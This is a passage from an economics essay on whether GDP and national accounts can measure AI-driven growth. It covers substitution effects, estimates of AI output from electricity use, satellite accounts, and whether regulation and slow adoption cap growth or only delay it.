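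Even then, a sudden acceleration would be visible for a while. Suppose half of all spending goes on goods whose output begins to double every year, and half on goods that grow by 1%. With a *θ* of 2, growth drops below 3% after about six years, but by then real GDP has doubled. With a *θ* of 1.5, the boom lasts about 11 years and real GDP roughly quadruples. The total rise due to the fast-growing goods is close to a factor of

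2^(1/(*θ*−1))

however fast they grow. This is the weak-link formula for tasks that become free while their old inputs stay idle, applied to goods that make up half of spending.

So new goods could completely hide an acceleration only if people shifted their spending to them almost at once. To keep real GDP growth at 3% while output of older goods doubles every year, people would have to spend 98% of their money on goods whose output grows by 1% a year. To keep growth below 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, they would have to spend only 71% on those goods. Trammell's mechanism could therefore easily keep measured growth below the explosive threshold during a very large expansion, but it could much less easily keep growth at an ordinary rate.

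Riedel also argued that growth would be fast as long as some people had desires with no natural limit, such as exploring other galaxies. If those people owned most of the machines, their tastes would get most of the weight in GDP.

Some evidence suggests that new goods have mattered a great deal. Trammell and Jones estimated living standards from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, and found that lifetime well-being may have risen more than fivefold since 1940. Conventional calculations from consumption give roughly a doubling. Trammell and Jones think new and better goods could naturally explain the gap. But their estimate depends heavily on the interest rate they used. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term US government debt, their method implies that well-being has fallen by more than half, which is hard to believe because antibiotics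 came into general use during this period.

### Trammell's forecast

Trammell sees about a 50% chance that growth will never exceed ten times its current rate long enough for output to grow at least tenfold. World growth is now around 3% a year, so his median forecast for the peak sustained rate is close to the 30% threshold.

Most of the probability comes from goods in fixed supply. He sees about a one in three chance that one of these permanently limits GDP before growth has risen tenfold. His candidates include minerals, natural beaches, historical artefacts, cleared flight paths for private jets, some aspects of government, and human contact. People with almost unlimited manufactured goods might spend nearly all their money on these, and GDP would then barely grow. He points out that a government could remove some of these bottlenecks by banning paid labour and the renting of beaches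 and artefacts, which would leave people worse off but let real GDP grow explosively again.

In the remaining two thirds of cases, machines can make everything, or at least good enough substitutes. Growth then depends on how fast robots can copy themselves. Trammell uses the octopus, which can multiply up to 250,000-fold in a year, as a lower limit on the fastest copying that is physically possible. With ordinary saving rates, copying at that speed would make growth about a million times faster than today's. A second argument is that robots working at 100 times human speed could fit the next thousand years of economic history into ten, though some research may have to happen one step at a time.

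He takes both arguments seriously but is very unsure how preferences would affect GDP in such a world. The middle half of his estimates for peak growth runs from ten times to a trillion times today's rate, which leaves a one in four chance that growth stays below the tenfold mark. His total is

⅓ + ⅔ × ¼ = ½

New goods play a smaller part in this forecast than in the rest of the essay. The second term is only one sixth, and it also covers regulation, slow adoption and everything else that might hold back a fully automated economy. The total is also sensitive to his inputs, and would be 36% if both were one in five. He says he is better at generating insights than at weighing them, and in the earlier interview with Epoch AI he called tenfold growth within fifty years more likely than not.

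He doesn't regard a low peak in real GDP growth as evidence of a small change. If new goods held that growth down in a fully automated economy, output of everything people can make today would still grow explosively.

### The felt pace of change

Trammell concedes that real GDP growth may be a reasonable index of how fast the world seems to be changing, provided that people's spending on a good roughly matches the attention they give it. In the food economy, concertgoers who already had enough to eat would hardly notice that harvests were still growing by 5% a year. The measure's dependence on the order of events is also less of a defect for this purpose, because the same overall change can feel more dramatic when it happens in one order than in another.

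This restores much of GDP's informativeness, since a change as large as the one that defines transformative AI should be hard to overlook. If real GDP doubled in four years, output of the things people spent most of their money on would be growing fast, and daily life would probably feel very different.

Low growth is harder to interpret, because how much people spend on something often differs from how much attention they give it. Many people spend a large part of their budget on rent but think about it very little, while a free chatbot can occupy someone for hours. People can also closely follow an AI system that they fear and don't want to buy.

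## What national accounts miss about AI, and the proposed repairs

Many economic statisticians agree that GDP gives a poor picture of AI but think the measure is worth repairing. It covers the whole economy under rules that most countries share, and governments and central banks already base decisions on it. These statisticians think the problems come mainly from missing data and outdated categories, which they can fix.

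Coyle and Poquiz describe gaps in the national accounts at every stage, from the inputs that AI companies use to the time AI saves people at home. Some of these gaps make GDP wrong, while others leave the total about right but hide AI's contribution to it.

### Where AI disappears from the figures

The most obvious gap in the national accounts is free use of AI. In May 2025, about 400 million people used ChatGPT each week, but only about 15.5 million subscribed to its standard paid plan. Statisticians record no household consumption of ChatGPT for most of the other users.

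A free service can lower GDP. If someone who used to pay $300 for help with a tax return asks a chatbot instead, consumption falls by $300 until that person spends the money on something else. Coyle and Poquiz expect that medical chatbots and faster legal work could similarly reduce recorded output, even though people get equal or better results. They accept that total output may eventually rise as the rest of the economy adjusts.

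The AI that firms buy is usually an intermediate good, and data on these purchases are thin. Surveys tend to lump AI services together with other software, or ask only whether a firm uses AI. According to Britain's Office for National Statistics, the share of businesses with at least ten employees that report using AI has risen from about 12% to 35% since late 2023, but the average number of AI technologies used by those businesses has risen only from 1.4 to 1.6. The share of businesses using AI also doesn't distinguish a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot from a firm that has automated half its work.

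AI's producers are also hard to identify in the national accounts. Bank Underground's *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?* (2026), on a blog by Bank of England staff, points out that Britain's industrial classification, which dates from 2007, has no category for them. A single data centre is split across several categories, with its shell under buildings, its servers under hardware and its models under software (The Next Web's *UK digital infrastructure investment hit £11.2bn in 2025*). When British GDP grew by 0.7% in the third quarter of 2026, ONS said that AI and cloud companies had reported some of the largest increases in turnover, but it could not say how much of the growth was due to AI (IBTimes UK's *UK GDP Jumps 0.7% as AI Investment Helps Drive Fastest Quarterly Growth*).

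None of this necessarily makes GDP wrong. If AI helps a law firm handle more cases at lower prices, GDP should include the extra cases even if nobody knows that AI was responsible.

Measuring quality poorly is more serious in final services, because no later sale corrects the error. Statisticians often value public services at what they cost to provide. If a hospital's AI system catches more cancers on the same budget, recorded output may not change, and if the system also lets the hospital employ fewer people, recorded output may fall. In private services, AI creates a different problem when it sets a separate price for each customer. If an airline adjusts fares to people's browsing histories, statisticians have no clear average price to put in the deflator.

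Computing also crosses borders. A British firm might use an American company's model on servers in Ireland, and trade statistics are seldom detailed enough to trace this. International guidance from October 2025 recommends recording cloud services according to who pays whom, because neither customers nor statisticians can reliably tell where the computing takes place. This rule is workable for trade figures but shows little about which countries' AI systems depend on foreign data centres.

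Changes in how people work are even harder to find in tables of what industries buy and sell. A newspaper might employ fewer reporters and have its editors check AI-drafted articles. The remaining staff would keep the same occupational code, although they now do a different job. The airline Qantas saved fuel by using AI to plan better routes, but statisticians would count the gain as part of total factor productivity, which does not identify its cause.

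Firms also spend money on reorganising themselves, and *Data investment in the UK, 2024* lists business processes and organisational practices among the investments that national accounts leave out. This omission is one source of the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity is first too low and later too high.

Coyle and Poquiz would add questions about individual tasks to labour surveys, collect diaries of how people spend their working time, and measure how long firms take to make things. These measures would show changes in work much sooner than GDP does. But they would not produce one comparable total, and much of the best data belongs to technology companies that may not want to share it.

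### Estimating AI output from electricity

Coyle and Poquiz also suggest electricity use as a rough indicator of AI use, since countries already measure it well. In the Bank of Canada working paper *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) built a full estimate of American AI production from electricity use.

A given mix of AI chips does roughly the same amount of computing for each unit of electricity. Korinek and McKelvey therefore used projections of data centres' power use, along with data on which chips the centres had, to work out how many hours each type of chip had run. They estimated that computing capacity grew about tenfold between 2023 and 2025.

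Next they multiplied the hours by the rental price of each type of chip. This gave spending of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, including computing that companies do on their own machines. An estimate based on chip sales was broadly consistent with these figures once they allowed for its worldwide coverage.

They then had to divide the computing between training (including all research and development of new models) and inference (running finished models for users). Almost no data exist on the actual split, so they assumed it was equal.

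To turn inference spending into real output, they sorted models into tiers by benchmark performance and tracked the price of the cheapest model in each tier from month to month. AI companies charge by the token, which is roughly a fragment of a word. The price per token at a given level of performance fell by about 97% a year, to one thirty-fifth of its previous level. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times longer each year, so users needed more tokens. The price of a given amount of useful output was therefore multiplied each year by

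2.2 ÷ 35 ≈ 1/16

which is a fall of about 94%. By comparison, statistical agencies treat quality-adjusted price falls of 20–30% a year as unusual even for semiconductors.

Spending on inference rose about 2.4-fold a year, so its real output rose about 2.4 × 16, or 39-fold. Computing used for training grew about 3.1-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model of a given quality by about two thirds a year. Together, these raised real training output almost ninefold a year. Averaging the inference and training figures gives about a 24-fold annual rise in AI production.

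### AI as an island economy

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a measure called AI GDP. They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services to people, and invests in new models for itself. The island's GDP is the value of its services and new models minus the value of its imports.

| Part of American AI GDP in 2025 | $ billion |
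|---|---|
| Computing used for training | +109.6 |
| Sales of AI services | +164.4 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labour for AI services | −11.0 |
| Data-centre labour | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

The total of about $250 billion is similar to the revenue of American passenger airlines. It estimates AI's contribution within the economy, so it can't be added to ordinary GDP. The table omits chips because they count as both an import and an investment, and the two entries cancel. Like ordinary GDP, the total doesn't deduct the value that chips lose as they age.

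Several of the entries are assumptions. Korinek and McKelvey assume that sales of AI services are one and a half times the cost of the computing behind them, based on limited data on companies' profit margins, and that labour for those services costs a tenth as much as the computing.

In nominal terms, AI GDP grew by about 145% a year. Estimated growth after adjusting for quality was about 2,600% in 2024 and slightly more in 2025. At that pace, an AI economy worth $42 billion in 2023 reaches $31 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 dollars, which is more than the entire US GDP of about $28 trillion in 2023. No one would have paid $31 trillion for the AI services and models of 2025, so the quality-adjusted figure is nearly useless for measuring AI's worth, though it does help show how fast AI production is expanding.

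### How much real growth could be missing

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, real US growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They call this an upper bound, and they do not claim that errors in measuring AI are yet large enough to change headline growth materially.

One reason for caution is that most AI services are intermediate goods. If statisticians overstate the price of the AI that a law firm buys, they understate the AI company's real output and the law firm's real inputs by the same amount. The errors cancel, and GDP is right as long as statisticians measure the legal services correctly. The error affects GDP when households buy the AI, when firms record it as investment, when it is exported, or when it improves a final service in ways that statisticians miss.

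The upper bound also depends heavily on the index formula. AI production was about 0.3% of American GDP in 2024. Valued at 2024 prices, a 24-fold rise in AI production adds about 7 points to growth the next year. At 2025 prices, it adds only about 0.7 points, because AI has become much cheaper. The Fisher index gives a little under 4 points, which is close to Korinek and McKelvey's figure. If statisticians could update the spending weights continuously as prices fell, the same rise would add only about 1.5 points.

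Their assumption that computing is split equally between training and inference matters much less. If two thirds of the computing went to inference, their method would give an AI GDP of about $265 billion in 2025, and AI production would rise about 29-fold a year. If one third went to inference, the figures would be about $236 billion and 19-fold. A change in the split over time could have a larger effect, but most of the growth comes from the quality adjustment.

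That adjustment relies on benchmarks, and Korinek and McKelvey admit that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain. A model that answers twice as many difficult science questions may be no better at summarising a meeting. Their index also tracks the price of the cheapest model in each tier, but many customers stay with a more expensive one because they trust it or have built their systems around it. For those customers, the index overstates the fall in prices.

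Even if the benchmarks tracked usefulness perfectly, people might not value the extra output much. Conversable Economist, an economics blog, suggests that users may value speed and power a lot up to some point and much less beyond it. Firms that can buy AI at a sixteenth of the old price will use it for jobs worth only a sixteenth as much. Korinek and McKelvey similarly note that people use needlessly powerful models for simple tasks. AI's small weight in GDP is therefore partly correct.

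### Why earlier gaps in the figures proved small

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. Productivity growth slowed in rich countries in the 2000s just as people began to spend hours a day on free websites, and some economists suspected that the slowdown existed only in the statistics. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf examined this in 2016, and Chad Syverson did so in 2017. Korinek and McKelvey report that both studies found statisticians had missed some output, but too little to explain the slowdown. If uncounted digital services were responsible, countries that used more of them should have had larger slowdowns, but the figures showed no such pattern.

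Korinek and McKelvey accept this finding but think AI could eventually be different. People still had to use better chips and free websites, so people's time and attention limited the effect on the economy. AI could replace workers altogether. Buyers might then compare its price with a human wage instead of the price of last year's model, and its price might fall more slowly. Growth in AI production now has little effect on nominal GDP, but it could then raise nominal GDP suddenly.

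This is a good reason to expect a larger economic effect from AI, but a weaker reason to expect a larger error in GDP. If AI replaced the workers in a car factory, statisticians would still count the cars. Errors would grow if AI mostly replaced people in medicine, teaching and law, where output is already hard to measure. The case for better data on AI production is stronger, since a government that saw capacity growing 24-fold a year would have some warning of a change that might show up in GDP only later.

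### New rules for data and AI models

Countries calculate GDP according to an international rulebook, the System of National Accounts (SNA). Its 2025 edition, the first in 17 years, classifies AI as a distinct type of software and, for the first time, treats data as an asset. Countries will not formally adopt it until 2030, according to The Business Times' *UK economy may actually be much bigger after statistics overhaul*.

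A separate category for AI will make investment in models easier to track. It should have little direct effect on GDP, because the previous edition already counted software and research as investment.

Statisticians will also have to decide how long a model lasts. ONS gives software a life of five years, as ABC Money's *UK net capital stock grows 1.8% to £6.1 trillion in 2025* (2026) reports. If ONS applied that life to a £1 billion model and wrote off an equal amount each year, it would still value the model at £800 million after a year, even if a better one had already replaced it. This would not affect GDP, which includes no deduction for ageing assets, but it would overstate how much useful AI Britain owned.

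The rule on data will change GDP itself. Suppose a supermarket pays staff £1 million a year to compile records of what its customers buy. Statisticians now treat those wages as a cost of selling groceries. Under the new rule, they will count the records as an asset worth roughly what it cost to produce them, which will add about £1 million to GDP.

The ONS was due to publish its first estimate of Britain's data assets on 17 December 2026. James Benford, its director general, said the amounts involved were probably 2–4% of GDP. In a speech to the DataIQ World Congress on 5 November 2025, he had put the equivalent spending at £60–120 billion a year. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, has suggested "a per cent or two".

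Adding 3% to GDP in every year raises its level but not its growth rate. If investment in data instead rises from 3% to 4% of previously measured GDP over ten years, counting it raises annual growth by only about 0.1 percentage points. The reform will therefore account more fully for what firms invest in, but it is unlikely to reveal much faster growth.

The SNA also values data in a way that AI may undermine. Most firms never sell their datasets, so it recommends valuing them by adding up the cost of labour, equipment and other inputs, with a mark-up for businesses that sell their output. If AI enables four people to do the work of the supermarket's ten, recorded investment falls even though the dataset is just as good. Benford has acknowledged this problem. The same can happen with software that firms write for themselves. The AI company Anthropic reports that the amount of code each person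 contributed rose ninefold in the two years to mid-2026. That increase would not show up in a calculation based on salaries unless the deflator allowed for it.

Coyle and Poquiz add that the value of training data depends on what AI models can do with it, so an old dataset may become more valuable without any further spending on it. They suggest experiments in which researchers train models on different data and compare the results. Prices from data exchanges could also help, but these are at an early stage, and successful data markets usually trade standardised units, such as financial data.

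### Renting AI through the cloud

National accounts treat buying a server as investment but renting one by the hour as a running cost. As firms get more of their AI through the cloud, the accounts record investment where companies own the machines, which may be far from where other companies use them.

The 2025 SNA deals with part of this. If a firm has a long contract for dedicated cloud hardware and bears the risk of operating it, the hardware counts as the firm's own investment. Software licences of a year or more count as the buyer's assets even if the software runs in the cloud. However, *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) points out that these rules do not cover pay-per-use access to AI models, which is how most firms get them.

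Whether this distorts GDP depends on what a firm does with the AI. Suppose an insurer spends $10 million a year on pay-per-use AI services and uses $7 million of it to process claims. With that $7 million, it is in effect renting capital from the AI company. Statisticians assign the income from that capital to the AI company, which makes insurance look less dependent on AI than it is, but total GDP is about right. If the insurer spends the other $3 million adapting a model that it will use for years, that spending is an investment. If statisticians treat it as a running cost, GDP is $3 million too low.

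Bontadini and colleagues think the existing rules for software that firms make for themselves could cover the second case. Statistical agencies would first have to find out which cloud spending went toward lasting assets, and firms may not record that spending separately.

### A separate account for AI

In September 2026 ONS described its plans for an AI thematic account, a kind of satellite account that tracks one activity in detail without changing headline GDP. ONS's *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account* says the account will follow the core principles of the national accounts, and identifies the product categories relevant to AI. Bringing these categories together in one account would show how much British companies spend on AI and how much of the country's output comes from producing it.

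ONS still has to settle what counts as AI, which country a multinational's AI activity belongs to, and who the economic owner of the assets is. Depending on how strictly ONS defines AI, the account might exclude ordinary software with a small AI feature or include most of the software industry. The account will also provide little information about living standards or changes in how people work unless ONS adds other data to it.

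An older satellite account, for unpaid household work, shows both the value and the limits of this approach. ONS puts this work, which GDP leaves out, at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52% of GDP, according to ABC Money's *ONS values unpaid household work at £1.5 trillion, 52% of GDP* (2026). But an earlier edition put the 2023 figure at 61%, and a review of methods has since lowered the whole series so that it never exceeds 58%. Much of the growth in the value of household transport, the largest item, came from higher fuel prices.

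Household robots would create a further problem. Coyle and Poquiz note that accounts covering housework usually value it at the cost of paying someone to do it. This method makes little sense once a machine does the laundry, and statisticians would need to estimate the return on the machine instead.

Korinek and McKelvey offer their estimates as building blocks for an American satellite account. Their method clearly improves on company revenues by including free use, since a chatbot needs computing power whether or not the user pays.

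### Asking people what free services are worth

GDP-B is a proposal by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues to add the benefits of new and free goods to GDP. To measure these benefits, researchers offer people money to give up a service for a period such as a month, and vary the offer to find out how much they would accept. The researchers can carry out some of the offers to give people a reason to answer honestly.

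If 100 million Americans would each have to be paid $20 a month to give up free chatbots, the service would be worth $24 billion a year to them. That is less than 0.1% of American GDP, so counting even a popular free service may add little to GDP. If the required payment rose to $200 a month within a few years, the value would be $240 billion a year, which would be hard to ignore.

Estimates for earlier services vary widely. An official 2016 review by the economist Charlie Bean found that free social media might have led statisticians to understate annual British growth by between a third and two thirds of a percentage point. The American calculation that Erdil and Besiroglu cited gave only 0.03 percentage points for free online content. The estimates cover different countries and services, but they differ more than tenfold, which is a reason not to rely on either.

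The answers also depend on what people are asked to give up. They might accept very little money to give up one chatbot if they could switch to another, but want a great deal to give up all of them. The answers also measure a product's full worth to people, which can be far above its market price. Tap water is cheap, although people would pay almost anything to avoid losing it entirely. Adding the full worth of chatbots to the market price of water would therefore make chatbots look far too important.

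GDP-B fills a gap in measuring household use that neither the new SNA nor an AI account based on company spending would fill. But it would not measure what firms gain from free AI, and real GDP would still depend on the order in which goods appear, a flaw that Trammell says no survey can repair.

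## Whether regulation and slow adoption cap growth or only delay it

Even perfect national accounts would show little growth if law and habit kept AI out of the industries where people spend most of their money. GDP would then measure output accurately, but nobody could use it to judge how capable AI had become.

Yudkowsky argued in his 2021 debate with Christiano that regulation already keeps rich economies from gaining much from faster invention. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but the company then needs years to get permission to sell it. If approval takes five years, AI that cuts the design time to an hour shortens the whole process by about 0.05%. He thought the same was true of aircraft, medical devices and houses. In his view, small improvements are blocked, and only inventions clever enough to get around the rules succeed. For example, a slightly better version of e-gold,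 an early digital currency, would have been illegal, so someone had to invent Bitcoin.

The vaccine example understates what AI could do within existing rules. Companies spend much of those years testing whether a product works, and most drugs that enter trials fail. If AI raised the share that succeed from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs.

### The industries with the most weight

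In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), the economist Eli Dourado goes through the largest industries one at a time. Housing is expensive in big cities mainly because of land-use rules, which depend on local politics. Even with the internet, American estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. New solar farms, pipelines and power lines face years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the United States had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years, and the Biden administration opposed cutting freight-train crews by even one person. In medicine, the cost of clinical trials had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient.

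Media is the one industry Dourado is sure AI will disrupt, because nobody needs a permit to publish. But media makes up only about 2% of world GDP. He guesses he has a million times more to watch and read than he did as a child in Portugal in the late 1980s, and he doubts another millionfold increase would change his life.

He admits he has misjudged technology before. As a teenager he streamed a surfing clip at about one frame per second and decided online video would never work. He adds that he would have been right to predict online video would contribute little to economic growth. That is harder to know than he suggests, because video calls kept many offices working during the pandemic, and people who fix a tap using a free video no longer pay a plumber.

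Dourado's argument applies better to particular steps than to whole industries. A builder subject to zoning laws can still use AI to order materials, and a hospital subject to clinical trial rules can still automate its billing. He grants that digital tools have improved oil exploration and turbine design.

The forum post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* applies this argument to the tests that forecasters use. If governments keep all but politically revolutionary AI out of housing and medicine, very strong AI tools could exist for a long period without a boom. Christiano's test would miss that period. The post points out that GDP didn't track computers replacing typists, and raises the question of which figures would have shown it. It also argues that the forces keeping AI out of housing probably wouldn't keep it out of AI safety research, so such a period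 could be useful to people trying to reduce the risks.

### One ban with three possible outcomes

Suppose that output can't change in industries that account for 40% of spending, and grows by 10% a year in the rest. GDP growth starts at 0.6 × 10% = 6%. Later growth depends on how spending shifts between the two groups of products, which depends on the elasticity of substitution between them.

| Elasticity | Growth at the start | After 10 years | After 20 years | After 30 years | Output after 30 years |
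|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.3 times the start |
| 1 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% | 5.6 times |
| 2 | 6% | 7.1% | 8.0% | 8.6% | 8.4 times |

With an elasticity of 0.5, people spend a growing share of their money on housing and health care, and the ban caps total output at 2.5 times its starting level, by the weak-link formula. With an elasticity of 1, output has no ceiling, but it grows at 6% instead of 10%. With an elasticity of 2, people switch to the unregulated products and growth gradually approaches 10%, so the ban mostly delays growth.

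The 40% figure isn't extreme, since health care and housing alone take roughly a third of American spending. The low elasticity is the most plausible of the three elasticities for these industries, because a cheap film is a poor substitute for a flat or a hip operation.

Lifting the ban can make growth jump. If the elasticity is 0.5, the government lifts the ban after 20 years, and the regulated industries catch up with the others over the next ten, growth averages about 24% a year in that decade. GDP growth would fall below 2% and then shoot up, even though the technology had improved at a steady 10% throughout. Christiano accepted a similar point about AI research. He thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up that research and then one day changed their minds.

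Few bans are permanent, but some last so long that they are almost the same as permanent ones for a forecaster. In 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban on supersonic flight, 52 years after it began.

### Licences

A licence that always takes the same time to get has a milder effect than a ban, because it lowers the level of output but not its growth rate. If a product improves by 10% a year and every version waits five years for approval, buyers get the version from five years ago. It still improves by 10% a year, but it is 38% worse than it would be without the wait. If progress speeds up, buyers see the faster improvement five years later.

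A regulator with limited staff can cap growth. If an agency can review only 50 drugs a year, companies that submit 500 instead of 100 only lengthen the queue. The cap lasts until the agency hires more reviewers or lets AI do some of the reviewing.

### Power lines and building sites

Physical limits work in much the same way. Suppose a country's data centres use 50 gigawatts and its grid can connect another 10 each year. Capacity grows by 20% in the first year, but by only 10% a year after five years and 5% after 15. If the amount of construction each year stays fixed, the growth rate shrinks towards zero. More efficient chips can offset this for a while, but preventing it permanently requires the construction industry itself to grow, with more electricians and transformer factories or with robots that do the work.

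A temporary stop only delays growth. In August 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres. If a region's computing capacity would otherwise triple each year, a six-month pause leaves capacity 42% below its previous path, and it stays six months behind unless companies catch up. Companies can also build in other states or generate their own power, so the national effect should be smaller than the local one.

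These limits matter for a reply to Dourado in the discussion of *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*. According to the reply, even if all his big industries stagnate, the semiconductor industry could become the main driver of faster growth by itself, around 2040 if it grows 30% a year or around 2030 if it grows 100% a year.

The figures in the slower case are roughly consistent. Chip sales were about 0.5% of world output in 2023, so growth of 30% in that industry added less than 0.2 percentage points to world growth. To add 3 points, chip sales would have to reach 10% of world output, which would take about 14 years if they grew by 30% a year and world output grew by 5%, both in current money. However, spending on chips would have to grow at that rate, not just the number of chips, and all the chips would need electricity. The reply expects energy use to rise, and is more optimistic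 than Dourado because solar panels and batteries are improving.

### Electric motors

Firms can take decades to reorganise around a new technology even when no law or shortage stops them. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David found that electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and didn't reach about half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s.

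Much of the delay arose because few owners wanted to scrap a factory that still ran. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through overhead shafts and belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor saved some fuel but kept the old layout. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

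This kind of delay spreads the same gain in output over more years, so it lowers peak growth but not the level that output eventually reaches. A technology could therefore be as important as electricity without ever causing explosive growth.

Software needs fewer new buildings than motors did, and AI, unlike a motor, could help with the reorganisation itself. But the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* finds that generative AI is spreading about as fast as personal computers did in the 1980s. American productivity growth didn't pick up until 1995, and Dourado thinks even that increase was arguably due to trade with China.

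### How far AI has spread through firms

The most useful American figures on AI adoption come from a survey in which the Census Bureau asks firms whether they used AI in the past two weeks. Until November 2025, the question covered only AI used to produce goods or services. It now covers any business function (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026), so older answers aren't comparable with newer ones.

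*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because the firms that use AI tend to be large. By July the unweighted share had risen to about 22% (Tran, *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, 2026). If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve at this pace, it will reach 80% in about seven years, but this projection is very rough because it extrapolates from a rise of four percentage points.

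Other surveys give much higher figures:

| Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| American workers, late 2025 | 41% (generative AI, for work) |
| Service firms in the New York Fed's region, 2026 | More than 60% |
| Manufacturers in the same region, 2026 | About half |
| Executives of some 6,000 firms in four countries, around the end of 2025 | 69% |
| Small firms whose owners took a Goldman Sachs course, 2026 | 86% |

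The workers' figure comes from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, and the regional ones from Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026). The other two appear in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない* (2026), a Japanese article about the executive survey, and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). The figures differ mainly because the surveys cover different people and different uses, so the trend within one survey is better evidence than any single adoption figure.

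Most firms that use AI don't use it for much. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of those in the Census survey use it in three or fewer business functions. In the New York region, a small share of each firm's workers account for most of the use. Only 18% of the AI users in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations. In the four-country survey, 89% of executives reported that AI had no effect on productivity over the previous three years, and 60% expected none over the next three.

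AI use has also grown without a matching rise in its reported effect on profits. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 44% of respondents' organisations were scaling AI up across the business, compared with 38% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at about 37%. The share reporting a large effect stayed at about 6%, so big successes probably did not become more common.

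Profits are an imperfect guide to output. If competing firms all cut their costs with AI, they may pass the savings on to customers. Real GDP would then rise while profits stayed the same.

The 6% of firms with large gains had redesigned their workflows instead of adding AI to existing ones, much as factories had to reorganize to benefit fully from electric motors. But this doesn't prove that redesign caused the gains, since well-run firms may be better both at redesigning workflows and at benefiting from AI.

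Firms that don't use AI seldom say they are prohibited from using it. Most say it doesn't apply to their operations, according to Garcia Luna (2026), in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. Liberty Street Economics reports that in the New York region, more than a third worried about privacy or security, a similar share worried about accuracy, and roughly a third lacked skilled staff. Cost was the least common reason. These answers suggest that learning and reorganisation are the main obstacles for most firms at present. But they hardly test Dourado's claim, because a builder who says that AI doesn't apply to his business may mean that his real problem is getting planning permission.

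### More code than finished software

Programming has few legal barriers, and programmers were among the first to use AI heavily, so it is a good test of what happens without regulation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many current developers without a recorded AI subscription use AI privately.

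Developers who used every generation of tools made 180% more commits (batches of code changes) and worked on 50% more projects, but released only 30% more finished versions. The gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release.

Agents that write and edit code alongside the developer have raised releases more than the earliest tools did, but there is little sign that they have loosened this bottleneck. With the earliest tools, which only completed lines as people typed, developers produced 3.3 times as much code and made 10% more releases. With the agents, they produced 8.4 times as much code and made 20% more releases. In both cases, each doubling of code came with about 6% more releases. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the newest tools, which work autonomously,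 because these tools can't release software themselves.

Demirer and his colleagues also looked at four large app stores. The number of new apps had grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not. Either the additional apps are poor or people need time to find them, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit.

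Demirer attributes the gap between code and releases to ways of working that predate AI. If that is right, the gap is a delay that firms can shorten with smaller teams, more reviewers or AI that reviews code well. It would become a cap only if people had to keep checking everything, either because the law required it or because they never came to trust the tools.

### Competition between countries

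Many people who expect explosive growth think that barriers to it would collapse once machines did every job better than people. Planning rules may survive when they reduce a country's annual growth by a percentage point, but they would be much harder to defend if a neighbour were growing by 25% a year. At that rate, the neighbour would catch up in ten years with a country whose economy started seven times larger and grew by 3% a year. The neighbour could then outspend the slower country on weapons, and would attract companies and skilled workers.

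Competition is strongest for goods that countries trade or use in war. It is weaker for the industries on Dourado's list, since people can't import cheap land for a house or a short commute. San Francisco has kept its housing scarce for decades even though other American cities build far more.

When Christiano doubted that the whole world would block new factories and robots, Yudkowsky answered that governments can all make the same choice without an agreement. He thinks open borders and more housing could double world output, yet rich countries restrict immigration. Similar fears among voters in different countries may be enough to produce similar laws on AI. Formal coordination is also easier for AI than for most technologies, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips.

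Governments restrict immigration despite its large potential economic gains, so large gains from AI might not overcome political resistance either. But no country has opened its borders fully and then overtaken its rivals, so governments have never had to respond to such an example. A single large country might set one by adopting AI widely. AI might also change the politics directly, for instance by writing thousands of letters in support of a housing project, although opponents could use it too.

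The first country to adopt AI much faster than the rest would be much easier to spot in its own GDP figures than in world output. A country that produces 2% of world output and grows by 25% a year adds only half a percentage point to world growth.

### Signs of a delay and signs of a cap

The best evidence would come from places that allowed AI in housing, medicine or transport before their neighbours did. If prices there fell sharply and the neighbours changed their laws within a few years, the barriers would only have delayed growth. If the neighbours kept their rules for decades despite the falling prices, the barriers would, for most practical purposes, cap growth. If prices hardly fell even where the law allowed AI, something other than regulation was holding these industries back.

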